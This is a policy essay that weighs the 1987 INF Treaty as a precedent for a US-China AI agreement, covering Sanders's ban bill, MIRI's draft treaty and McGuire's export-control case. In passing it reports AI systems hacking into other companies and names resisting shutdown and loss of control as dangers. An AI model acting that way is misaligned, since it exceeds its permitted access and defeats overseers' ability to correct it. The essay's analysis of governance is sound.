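# The 1987 INF Treaty as a Model for an AI Agreement Between Rival States

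## The missiles, the treaty and the talks on AI

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, when each country still had thousands of nuclear warheads ready for use against the other. Each side destroyed its missiles in this range and let the other's inspectors watch. The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew.

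The United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and officials in both countries worry about what those systems could do. Some politicians and researchers cite the INF Treaty as proof that rivals can limit a dangerous technology while they remain rivals. Others draw the opposite lesson from its history, or think that a missile treaty is a poor guide to an agreement on software.

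### Missiles built for Europe

A missile's range largely determines whom it can threaten. Intercontinental missiles, which fly more than 5,500 km, can travel between the Soviet Union and the United States. Intermediate-range missiles can't fly that far, but they can reach London or Madrid from the western Soviet Union, and Soviet territory from West Germany.

The weapon behind the dispute was the Soviet RSD-10, which NATO called the SS-20 and Moscow began to deploy in 1976. It carried three nuclear warheads of 150 kilotons each, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and could send each to a separate target up to about 5,000 km away. Western estimates put its accuracy at around 300 metres. The SS-4 and SS-5 missiles it replaced each had a single warhead, were inaccurate and took a long time to prepare, and their launch sites were hard to hide. The SS-20 travelled on a vehicle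 that could leave its base and hide in a forest. Its range was also just short of 5,500 km, the threshold above which SALT II, the 1979 strategic arms agreement, classified a land-based missile as intercontinental.

The SS-20s worried Western European governments partly because they were unsure the United States would defend them. A Soviet SS-20 strike on West Germany would leave American territory untouched. An American president would then have to choose between holding back and answering with intercontinental missiles, which would invite an attack on American cities. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, raised this concern in a 1977 speech. On 12 December 1979 NATO adopted its dual-track decision to offer Moscow talks on the SS-20s and to deploy new missiles of its own if the talks failed.

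NATO planned to deploy 572 missiles, made up of 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. A ballistic missile is powered by a rocket for the first part of its flight and then follows an arc under gravity. The Pershing II had a range of about 1,800 km and could reach its target within about ten minutes of launch. The cruise missiles were small, winged, pilotless jets that flew low to avoid radar. They could travel about 2,500 km, but they flew slower than sound, so a long flight took hours.

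To Moscow, the balance seemed to favor the United States. No SS-20 could hit the United States, while a Pershing II in West Germany could hit the Soviet Union with almost no warning. China also had a stake, although it was not asked to sign the treaty. About a third of the roughly 1,800 intermediate-range systems in Soviet service were east of the Urals, including 162 SS-20s that threatened Chinese targets. It took six years of talks, with a Soviet walkout in 1983, to reach a treaty that addressed these concerns.

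### What the treaty required

The INF Treaty's central obligation was for each party to eliminate its intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles and have none thereafter (treaty text reproduced by the Reagan Library, 1987). The treaty defined intermediate-range missiles as ground-launched missiles able to fly more than 1,000 km and up to 5,500 km, and shorter-range missiles as those able to fly from 500 to 1,000 km. The negotiators also listed the existing missiles by name, which left little room for argument about which ones had to be eliminated.

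| | Intermediate-range | Shorter-range | Tested but never deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pershing II; BGM-109G cruise missile | Pershing IA | Pershing IB |
| Soviet Union | SS-20; SS-4; SS-5 | SS-12; SS-23 | SSC-X-4 cruise missile |
| Time allowed for elimination | 3 years | 18 months | 6 months |

Either side could have rebuilt the missiles it destroyed, so the treaty also banned production and flight tests. The production ban extended to launchers and individual rocket stages. The treaty also set rules in advance for deciding whether a new missile design was banned. A new ballistic missile's range was the longest distance to which its owner had tested it, and a new cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. If one missile of a type fell within the banned range, every missile of that type was banned, so neither government could claim that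 some were a harmless variant.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) notes that the ban covered both conventional and nuclear missiles, so the two sides did not have to dispute what a given missile carried. The ban applied only to missiles launched from land. Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft stayed legal at any range, so the US Navy kept its Tomahawk cruise missiles even though the treaty abolished the BGM-109G, a land-based version of the same weapon. The treaty also exempted missiles that had been built and tested solely to intercept objects in the air or in space.

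Elimination meant physically destroying the weapons by methods that a protocol to the treaty specified for each type. Crews burned or blew up the stages of each Pershing II and cut its launcher in two away from the assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt it back together. They cut cruise missile airframes in half lengthwise. During the first six months, each side could also eliminate up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them.

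The protocol allowed the owner to remove the nuclear device and the guidance system before destroying a missile, and the owner was free to reuse the nuclear material. The Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* calls the INF Treaty the first agreement to reduce nuclear arms instead of setting ceilings on them, which is right about the missiles but not about the nuclear devices they carried.

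The US Senate approved the treaty on 27 May 1988, and it entered into force on 1 June. By May 1991, just inside the three-year limit, the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American by the Atomic Archive's count. Each side had the right to inspect the other's sites for 13 years, a level of access the Soviet Union had long refused.

The treaty had no expiry date. Either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had put its supreme interests at risk, and it had to say what those events were. The United States used this clause in 2019, and its withdrawal took effect on 2 August. Mark Esper, then defence secretary, said in a statement on the Department of War's website that Russia was producing and fielding a missile that the treaty prohibited.

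### What an agreement on AI would have to deal with

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Computers set these numbers automatically during a training run, a long computation in which the system predicts what comes next in enormous quantities of text and other data, and adjusts its parameters slightly after each error. Further training then shapes how the model follows instructions and carries out tasks.

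The processing power this takes is called compute. Analysts measure it in chips or in total calculations. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Companies keep the chips in data centres, which are buildings the size of warehouses or larger that have their own cooling plant and use a lot of electricity. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so this year's frontier model may not be one next year.

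Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, and copying one costs almost nothing, so what the developer does with the weights matters a great deal. Some companies keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, which they cannot later take back. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter these open-weight models.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to treat advanced AI as a matter of security. Washington restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Washington was also considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to their country's most capable models. That same month, Xi Jinping was presenting China as the champion of open-source AI, so Beijing's position was not settled.

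Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, including the systems people use today. An American official who speaks of an SI agreement may mean one that covers only current chatbots and the software built on them.

The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, lists the dangers of AI that dominated public debate in September 2026: loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Loss of control means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend and that they can no longer correct it or shut it down. The worry about bioterrorism is that a capable model could help a small group overcome technical obstacles that once stopped everyone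 except advanced state laboratories. The Center for International Security and Strategy, a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the biological risk similarly. It adds a danger specific to rivals, that one government could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for a deliberate attack by the other.

These dangers call for more than one kind of agreement. A warning system may be enough to stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control. The remedy for that, if there is one, is probably to limit what companies may train and under what safeguards. People who invoke the INF Treaty usually have such limits in mind, but the two governments have so far talked mainly about warnings.

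### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Official talks on AI began under President Joe Biden, with a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. It went poorly as a conversation between specialists: according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The mismatch may have reflected different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the United States saw it as a way to manage specific technological risks.

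The clearest result of the Biden years came that November in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of principle, with no means of verifying compliance and no limits on AI development.

After Geneva, more than two years passed without another official dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi agreed to start one when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua institute, found the length of the gap remarkable, given how fast the technology had moved and how many incidents had involved frontier systems. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first on AI between the two countries under the Trump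 administration.

The teams met on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI discussions alongside consultations on trade. The American position was awkward. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed out that Trump was rejecting such guardrails in public while American officials discussed them in private. According to ThePrint, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America thought that outcomes would probably be limited, but that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start.

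The summit produced roughly that. On 25 September the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two items but uses only the term "artificial intelligence". China's account of the leaders' conversation went a little further, with Xi speaking of jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it saw no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole.

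Some commentators likened the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, this had hardly changed. In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who by then led much of the American work, held out the prospect of a broader dialogue. It was to cover sharing methods for testing advanced models as well as direct alerts, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), had still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would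 follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent had said in his speech that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On his return, Bessent listed an understanding about military AI among the trip's major achievements. In a television interview the day after the meeting, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This appears to go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The understanding's significance is hard to judge because, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work.

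Nothing the United States and China have announced restricts what either may train, build or release, and they have kept competing over chips during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent argued in an interview that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.

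## The case that the treaty shows rivals can agree during a race

Some American politicians and researchers want a binding limit on how capable AI may become, which goes far beyond the dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. Many of those who think the two governments could agree to such a limit cite the 1987 INF Treaty. They argue that if Reagan and Gorbachev could scrap a class of nuclear missiles during an arms race, Washington and Beijing can agree to stop short of superintelligence.

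### Sanders's appeal to Reagan and Gorbachev

The best-known politician to argue this is Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont. In spring 2026 he convened American and Chinese scientists at the US Capitol to discuss the risks of AI. The foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft described him then as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on those risks. It also quoted Bessent, who thought the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

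On 11 May, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, Sanders published *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He wanted scientists from both countries to share technical information and define dangerous behaviour in AI systems. He also wanted safe and effective models and progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated arms control at the height of the Cold War, he wrote, and Trump and Xi should do "nothing less" given the danger from AI.

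Sanders developed the comparison in an article for Fox News on 1 September. Reagan and Gorbachev led countries with very different political and economic systems, but both understood that a nuclear war would benefit no one. When humanity's survival is at stake, he wrote, "adversaries have an obligation to reduce the danger." He thought the same applied to AI, since neither country gains from a race to build machines that people can't control.

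Later that month Sanders appealed to Trump's pride in making deals, as Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reported on 14 September. Six days later, Sanders (2026) repeated the appeal on Substack, urging Trump to make "the deal of the century" with Xi by agreeing to a treaty that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. He cited "a nuclear arms agreement in the 1980s" without naming it, but he must have meant the INF Treaty, the only arms reduction treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev concluded.

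Sanders also wants American law to ban superintelligent AI. On 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

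The ban would cover more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Researchers usually call that artificial general intelligence, a lower bar than superintelligence. Read broadly, the definition might cover models that companies already sell. It also covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

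An act of Congress can't bind laboratories in China, so the bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Sanders needs the example of 1987 because a ban that only American companies obeyed would leave the danger in place.

### The argument step by step

Sanders makes his case in a few sentences. Set out in full, and with the treaty's details added, it runs as follows:

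1. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile to each other, and they still reached an agreement.
2. They removed a whole class of weapon, where earlier agreements had only capped numbers.
3. They inspected each other's sites, so neither had to take the other's word.
4. Both cared more about the shared danger than about the advantage the missiles gave them.
5. The United States and China are also rivals who face a shared danger, so they too can reach an agreement.

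The first premise has the strongest support. Gorbachev signed the treaty four years after the Soviet walkout, while the two countries were still rivals, so rivals evidently don't have to become friends before they can agree. But relations had already improved by 1987, and "the height of the Cold War" describes 1983 better. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence that rivals can agree when they are most hostile.

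The second premise matters because Sanders wants a ban. A cap would make little sense if a single superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up missiles that they had already built, understood and could count, but nobody has yet built superintelligence. That may make superintelligence easier to give up, since there is no arsenal to destroy and no military service to argue for keeping it. It could also make giving it up harder, because each government can imagine that superintelligence would bring it enormous wealth or power.

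Supporters emphasize inspection because Washington and Beijing trust each other little. The INF Treaty shows that a secretive government can accept foreign inspectors at its missile sites. Whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run is a separate, technical question.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute because it is a claim about motives, and some explanations of the Soviet decision give more weight to pressure than to shared fear. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), an essay co-written by former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, makes a broader case for the premise. It argues that the two superpowers found "islands of shared interests" even while each sought superiority. For example, they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout, and they agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance. The essay mentions the INF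 Treaty as one of several such agreements.

The shared danger could be greater with AI, as Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its opponents, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including the people who built it. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain from winning the race. Scher acknowledges that many people don't yet believe it, and that the world generally regards nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as dangerous, but not AI. In 1987, by contrast, both leaders already believed that nuclear war would be a disaster.

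### What MIRI takes from the INF Treaty

MIRI has gone further than Sanders and drafted an agreement. Its researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles, with notes on the precedents for each.

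The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. The two would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, so either could block a decision. Members would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so. The agreement would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, as well as research that could make AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Owners of AI chips would have to keep all but small clusters in monitored facilities. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes.

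An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a new international agency under a council of fifteen states that would mostly decide by majority vote. The later draft still has a central technical body, but the United States and China would each receive all its information and run their own checks. This is closer to the INF Treaty, under which each side judged the other's compliance for itself.

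Scher and colleagues borrow mostly from treaties other than the INF Treaty. They model the basic promise on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons. They take short-notice inspections and dispute procedures from the Chemical Weapons Convention. For numerical limits, they cite a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They compare the restrictions on research with a 1946 American law that made information about atomic weapons secret by default.

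They cite the INF Treaty in their notes on six articles:

| Subject of the article | What Scher and colleagues cite from the INF Treaty |
|---|---|
| Institutions | The parties themselves carried out and verified the treaty, as they did under the later START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons |
| Gathering chips in declared sites | Neither side could interfere with the other's national technical means, meaning its satellites and other monitoring from outside; several other treaties had the same rule |
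| Chip production | Thirteen years of inspections, and a permanent watch at factory gates where inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles big enough to hold a missile |
| Use of chips | The same watch at the gates, as an example of a method that would be too weak on its own, since inspectors could not enter the factory |
| Intelligence and short-notice inspections | The combination of national technical means with inspections on the ground |
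| Withdrawal | A treaty of unlimited duration can still end when a party leaves |

Portal monitoring, which means watching the factory gates, is the only specific measure that MIRI traces to the INF Treaty alone. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, credits the treaty by name with only inspection and "limited perimeter monitoring".

Scher and colleagues cite two treaties as examples of states cutting arms below their existing levels: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which states scrapped dozens of warships, and START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. They do not use the INF Treaty as a precedent for destroying anything, although it is best known for the weapons it eliminated. Their own agreement would let most AI chips keep running under supervision. They considered destroying the chips, which would lengthen the time a cheating state needed to build a superintelligence.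 But they think monitoring can work, and they doubt that the extra time would be worth losing the chips' other uses.

### Proof of possibility and design to copy

People who cite the INF Treaty may mean that it proves rivals can make such agreements at all, or that negotiators could copy its provisions for an AI agreement. The first claim requires only that the treaty happened, while the second requires AI to resemble missiles in the ways that made those provisions work.

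Sanders relies on the first claim. He wants to persuade people that Trump and Xi could strike a deal, but he does not say how inspectors would check it. The Rundown AI's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* notes that he also does not say how governments would define and enforce a pause. His plan departs from the INF history, in which NATO deployed its own missiles while offering to give them up. The pause in his bill would bind American companies whether or not China had agreed to anything. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

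The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* responds to the Fox News article by arguing that nuclear treaties cover physical objects in known places, while software is harder to track. This is a good objection to copying the INF Treaty's design. It is a weaker objection to the claim that rivals can agree, although Sanders would eventually need a way to verify compliance with his treaty. MIRI's answer is to control the chips, which are also physical objects.

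Scher and colleagues need the first claim for each part of their plan, and the second only for the few provisions they adapt. They write that precedent shows that a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective." They rely on arguments about AI itself as evidence that their plan would work.

Scher gives a similar warning in his talk. He wants listeners to conclude that regulating AI isn't a crazy idea, since governments have done comparable things to some extent, but not that such a treaty would be "super normal" and that everyone knows how to write one. He lists differences that make AI harder to regulate. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build most AI. The abilities that make an AI system useful are often the same ones that make it dangerous. There is also far more money at stake than in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage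 the ozone layer. Scher puts the market for those chemicals at around $10 billion and the value of the chipmaker Nvidia at $4 trillion. A market's size and a company's value are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is enormous.

Kissinger's essay also warns against copying the past: history, it says, "is not a cookbook".

### How much one success can show

One objection is that a single success is weak evidence of how often such talks succeed. Advocates naturally cite the negotiations that ended in a signature, and without a count of the failures, the success rate could be one in two or one in fifty.

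One important failure came in 1946, when the United States proposed putting all atomic weapons under a United Nations authority and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Kissinger's essay argues that calls to pause AI, abolish it or put it under a global body repeat nuclear-era proposals that failed because they required leading states to give up some sovereignty. It adds that no great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

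The INF Treaty doesn't refute that last claim, because both countries had already developed the missiles it banned and kept other ways of delivering nuclear weapons. As a precedent for banning something new, MIRI's researchers cite an international protocol against lasers designed to blind people. That protocol is closer in form, but no state's survival depended on blinding lasers.

MIRI replies that a lack of political will is often a true description of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't." The INF talks fit this well, since anyone judging by their record at the end of 1983 would have predicted failure. But the reply depends on something changing, and MIRI suggests a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support, or policymakers who take the danger more seriously. Recent events have already tested this to some degree. According to Sanders's Senate office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta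 all acknowledged in the weeks before he announced his bill that their AI systems had hacked into other companies. The September summit still produced no limits on AI.

Supporters can also argue that if the danger is great enough, even a small chance of success justifies serious negotiations. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. This argument gives governments a reason to negotiate, but it doesn't make agreement more likely.

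MIRI also does not expect governments to sign the whole agreement at once. In the path it sketches, the two countries first make joint declarations and begin to share information. They then set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of major training runs. They negotiate limits only after that. Three days before the White House announced the summit's results, Campbell (2026) similarly judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible. The incident channel resembles the secure channels in MIRI's second stage. Neither government has announced that it will notify the other of its training runs.

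## The case that agreement comes only when one side stops expecting to win

MIRI's researchers think that governments could agree to limit AI once they take the danger seriously enough. Chris McGuire doubts that fear of a shared danger will lead them to agree. He led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, and before that he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, he argues that rivals limit an important weapon only when they are already equals or when one of them has given up hope of winning. China still hopes to win in AI, so McGuire wants the United States to pull further ahead before negotiating limits.

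Like Sanders, he thinks the two countries will eventually need an agreement on dangerous models. But he writes that both governments regard leadership in AI as vital to their survival and put safety second. China would refuse a deal that froze its current position behind the United States, and the United States would refuse one that let China catch up.

### Eight treaties

McGuire's evidence is a list of agreements that Washington made with Moscow between 1963 and 2010.

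| Agreement | What it limited | McGuire's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963); Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Nuclear tests anywhere except underground; then large underground tests | The rules were the same for both, and both had already tested a great deal and collected the data |
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range nuclear missiles, frozen at existing numbers | The Soviet Union kept more missiles, while the United States kept its lead in warheads per missile |
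| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | The caps were the same. The United States had better technology, but the Soviet Union had deployed more, and cheap Soviet missiles could have overwhelmed any American defence |
| SALT II (1979); START (1991); New START (2010) | Long-range missiles and bombers | Both sides had the same ceilings |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range | It favoured the United States, because Moscow had decided that it could not win |

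Unlike the other agreements, the INF Treaty favoured the United States. The Soviet Union destroyed 825 launchers and the United States 283, and the exemption for missiles on ships and aircraft suited the Americans, who were ahead in both. McGuire thinks Gorbachev accepted these terms because he no longer believed his country could afford the arms race, particularly as American advances in missile defence and precision weapons weakened its position. There are other explanations of Gorbachev's decision, but McGuire's policy depends on this one.

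He concludes from the list that two states of unequal strength have never agreed to limit a critical technology in a way that required the leader to give up its overall advantage. He adds that no agreement between such states to limit a critical technology has held back the weaker one before it concluded that it had lost the race.

### "Maximum pressure"

McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, describes three ways to change China's attitude. The United States could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope it then kept its promises. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. Or it could tighten the controls until China saw no prospect of catching up. McGuire calls this last option "maximum pressure" and considers it the only responsible one.

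Export controls are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad. American controls also apply to foreign companies, because nobody can make advanced chips without some American technology. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms, so its companies depend on chips they buy, rent or smuggle. To close all these routes, he wants to ban the sale of even the less advanced AI chips to China, require licences for large orders anywhere in the world, and cut off Chinese access to American cloud services and leading models, according to Defence Matters' summary of his Financial Times article. He would also stop exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

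McGuire estimates that much tighter controls could lengthen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, but he does not explain how he arrived at these figures. He also writes that AI models are doubling in capability every four months. If so, an eight-month lead makes American models four times as capable as China's, and a 24-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. With a lead that large, he argues, Beijing would see American AI as a profound threat to its security and would welcome a treaty that put even modest limits on it. China would have little bargaining power but would probably comply, for fear that the United States would catch it cheating and retaliate. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, describes the same hope among American policy hawks, who think China might take a poor deal soon to avoid a worse one later.

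McGuire does support a narrow dialogue on safety in the meantime, provided that export controls are not on the agenda.

American policy has only partly followed his advice. The Commerce Department's November rule restricts rented chips and requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to pass three more measures by the end of the year, including one that would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. But Washington had also approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee's count in a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations.

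### How well the rule fits the treaties

Eight agreements are a small sample, and the same two rivals made all of them. McGuire's policy depends on one part of the rule, that a state will accept a bad deal once it stops expecting to win, and only the INF Treaty supports that part. If Gorbachev signed mainly for other reasons, none of the eight does. McGuire could fairly answer that history offers no larger sample, and that Sanders also relies heavily on the INF Treaty.

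"Parity" means different things in different treaties. In SALT II, START and New START it means equal ceilings, which anyone can check. In SALT I it means that the Soviet lead in land-based intercontinental missiles (about 1,600 to 1,054) made up for the American lead in warheads. Rivals usually have different strengths, so anyone looking back at a signed treaty can find some balance in it.

In AI, too, one side's strengths can be weighed against the other's. Mallaby (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast conversation with McGuire, argues that a lead of three to six months in models may matter less than how quickly a country puts them to use. If China were faster at that, it and the United States might already count as equals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. McGuire replies that no such advantage could make up for a lead of 18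 to 24 months. He may be right, but his reply implies that parity depends on how the different strengths are weighed, and there is no agreed way to do that for AI.

The 1963 test ban fits McGuire's argument worst, because the United States then had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. McGuire says only that "nearly every" agreement came at a time of parity, and his stronger claim still holds, because the treaty allowed underground tests and the Soviet Union kept catching up. But the treaty shows that unequal rivals can agree to reduce a danger if the agreement lets the race continue.

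McGuire writes that nuclear talks achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, and that nine months later the two governments had agreed on both the test ban and a hotline. His account of the test ban involves neither parity nor defeat. He is right that waiting for a disaster would be a terrible plan, but he accepts that a fright can bring rivals to an agreement, which is close to what MIRI says.

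### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval race that followed the First World War is the obvious possible counterexample. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. The agreement allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000 (a ratio of 5:5:3), and France and Italy less. The countries scrapped ships, including many still under construction, and mostly stopped building new ones for ten years.

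Japan's reasons for accepting a treaty that kept it the weaker power largely support McGuire, although the choice itself seems to contradict him. The navy was taking nearly a third of the government's budget, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, had concluded that Japan could not outbuild the United States. Katō Kanji, an admiral on the same delegation and no relation, wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and thought 60 per cent dangerous. The minister overruled him, so Japan's decision to give up the race reflected one official's judgment rather than a consensus.

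In return for accepting fewer ships, Japan got promises that the United States would not build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, and that Britain would not build them in Hong Kong. Without stronger bases there, the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan, so the Japanese navy could still be strong in its own waters. A weaker state may therefore not have to give up all hope of winning before it agrees, if the stronger one can make it safe in the place it cares about most.

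Britain and the United States are harder for McGuire to explain. Britain, which had long had the world's largest navy, accepted equality with the United States. The United States was behind, but it stopped a building programme that would probably have put it ahead within a few years. A trailing state with good reason to expect victory thus agreed to hold itself back, which McGuire says has never happened. However, his rule concerns agreements between two states, and this one had five parties. Britain and the United States were also much friendlier than Washington and Beijing are now, and Congress did not want to pay for the ships. The treaty shows that the rule is not universal, but it is weak evidence that bitter rivals would do the same.

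The later history of the Washington Naval Treaty is a warning to any state that hopes to lock in an advantage. Many Japanese officers resented the treaty's ratio, and their faction gained power in the navy during the 1930s. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

### Whether a longer lead would bring a deal

If the controls worked and the United States moved two years ahead, it would have less to fear from China and might see no reason to limit its own companies. McGuire, however, thinks a longer lead would make limits easier to accept. He told the council's president in Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that a small lead could force an American president to choose between stopping AI systems from hacking companies and staying ahead of China. With a bigger lead, the president could adopt safety rules and still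 stay ahead.

That explains why Washington might regulate its own laboratories, but not why it would sign a treaty. A better reason for a treaty is that a lead only postpones the problem. If American models could help someone make a biological weapon in 2028, Chinese models might do the same by 2030, and Washington would still want Beijing to control those models.

The early nuclear years partly support McGuire, because a huge lead did not stop American officials from wanting a deal. In 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Secretary of War Henry Stimson proposed sharing control of them with Moscow and London, according to the essay on Henry Kissinger's website. But the Soviet Union rejected the plan Washington put forward in 1946 and tested its own bomb in 1949, about four years after the Americans. That lead was twice what McGuire hopes for in AI, and it did not persuade Stalin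 that he had lost the race. Export controls can likewise widen a gap without changing what Beijing believes about its chances.

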